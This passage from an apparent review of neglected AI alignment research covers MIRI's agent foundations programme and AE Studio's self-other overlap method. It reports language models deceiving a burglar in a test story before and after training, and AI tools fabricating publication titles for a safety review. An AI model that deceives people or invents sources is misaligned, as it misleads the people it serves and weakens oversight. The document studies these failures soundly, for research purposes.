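Comparing an autoencoder with a linear probe on one practical task takes days or weeks once the autoencoder exists. If more groups had done this in 2023, the field might have started fewer projects that assumed the autoencoder's features would be better. Nanda's team deserves some credit for running the comparison on a method it had helped to develop, and for publishing the result.

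### MIRI's agent foundations

In 2014, MIRI set out a mathematical research programme to understand how an ideal agent should reason about itself, other agents and mathematical facts it has not yet proved. Its best-known result, published in 2016, was logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. If these probabilities are used as prices, no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

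Logical inductors appear in the 2023 Graveyard, although MIRI proved what it set out to prove and the result was original. The algorithm is far too slow to use, and it is unclear how much the result helps with aligning a real system.

MIRI has explained why it stopped. In 2020 it reported that a separate line of research, which it began in 2017 and kept mostly private, had largely failed. In its January 2024 strategy update, it judged alignment research very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe, and ranked policy first, public communication second and research third. The agent foundations team left later that year, and the 2024 review added "MIRI Agent Foundations" to its Graveyard, with a note that some of the team continued elsewhere.

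MIRI worked on these ideas for about ten years before dropping them, so this was not a fast dismissal. It concluded that too little time was left, not simply that the ideas were wrong.

Others expect to have more time or hope for faster progress. Vanessa Kosoy develops a mathematical theory of learning agents, Alex Altair's group Dovetail tries to formalise what agents are, and Wentworth studies natural abstractions. In 2024 the review listed about three staff and $123,000 in announced funding for Kosoy's agenda, and two staff and $60,000 for Altair's. A direction that small can end because one person leaves, regardless of what people think of the idea.

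For 2025, Arb Research lists ten outputs under agent foundations, ten under natural abstractions, six under Kosoy's agenda and four under "tiling agents", the study of how an AI could modify itself without changing its goals. It also quotes Abram Demski, a former MIRI team member. For ten years he had watched research partnerships drift apart over "matters of taste", but in the spring of 2025 he felt that he and his usual colleagues had "arrived at a shared space". They may be converging on something true, or a small group of friends may have come to share an intuition.

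AI can now prove difficult theorems, so a researcher in agent foundations with a precise conjecture may get an answer much sooner than MIRI could in 2016. Choosing definitions that will matter for real systems is still hard, and proving a theorem doesn't show that its definitions were the right ones. Nobody yet knows whether those who dismissed agent foundations early were right.

### AE Studio's search for neglected approaches

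AE Studio, a software consultancy, deliberately looks for neglected and creative alignment agendas. It first put its profits into brain-computer interfaces, hoping that people with enhanced abilities would be better at solving problems such as alignment. As its staff came to expect powerful AI sooner, it moved towards working on alignment directly. Its staff build quick prototypes for theorists who lack engineers. It looks especially for "negative alignment taxes", meaning methods that make a model both safer and more capable.

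According to the reviews, the programme had 1 to 10 staff in 2024 and 15 in 2025. Its best-known result is self-other overlap, which was inspired by empathy research suggesting that the brain represents oneself and other people in partly similar ways. The researchers train a language model to have similar internal activations for pairs of prompts that differ mainly in whether they are about the model or someone else. If deceiving someone requires a model to represent that person's position differently from its own, this training should make deception harder.

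Marc Carauleanu and colleagues tested the method in late 2024 with a story in which a burglar asks the model which room contains a valuable object. Mistral 7B pointed the burglar to the wrong room 73.6% of the time before training and 17.2% afterwards. Deceptive answers fell from 100% to 9.3% in a 27-billion-parameter model and from 100% to 2.7% in a 78-billion-parameter one. The models lost little or none of their general ability.

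These are large effects for a simple method, but the training prompts resembled the test story. The models may have learned only to give the same answer about themselves and others in such stories, rather than to be honest. It is also unclear whether the method would work on a model with a strong reason to deceive, or whether it would worsen performance on tasks that require tracking other people's false beliefs.

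AE Studio has also reported that networks become simpler when they learn to predict their own internal states. It has surveyed alignment researchers and studied when language models describe themselves as having experiences. Of this work, only self-other overlap has so far produced something close to an alignment method, and it is still a promising pilot.

Outsiders have found it hard to follow the programme, even with the review meant to help them. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* first listed three titles as the programme's outputs and one critique of it, but a commenter from AE Studio pointed out that none of the four existed. The AI tools the reviewers had used seemed to have fabricated them. The reviewers later replaced the titles, and the entry now lists no critique.

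AE Studio's results don't show how often researchers reject good ideas either, because the company picks neglected ideas that its own staff find promising, and some may have been neglected only because nobody had thought of them. It could help by also publishing its failures and noting which ideas other researchers had rejected and why.
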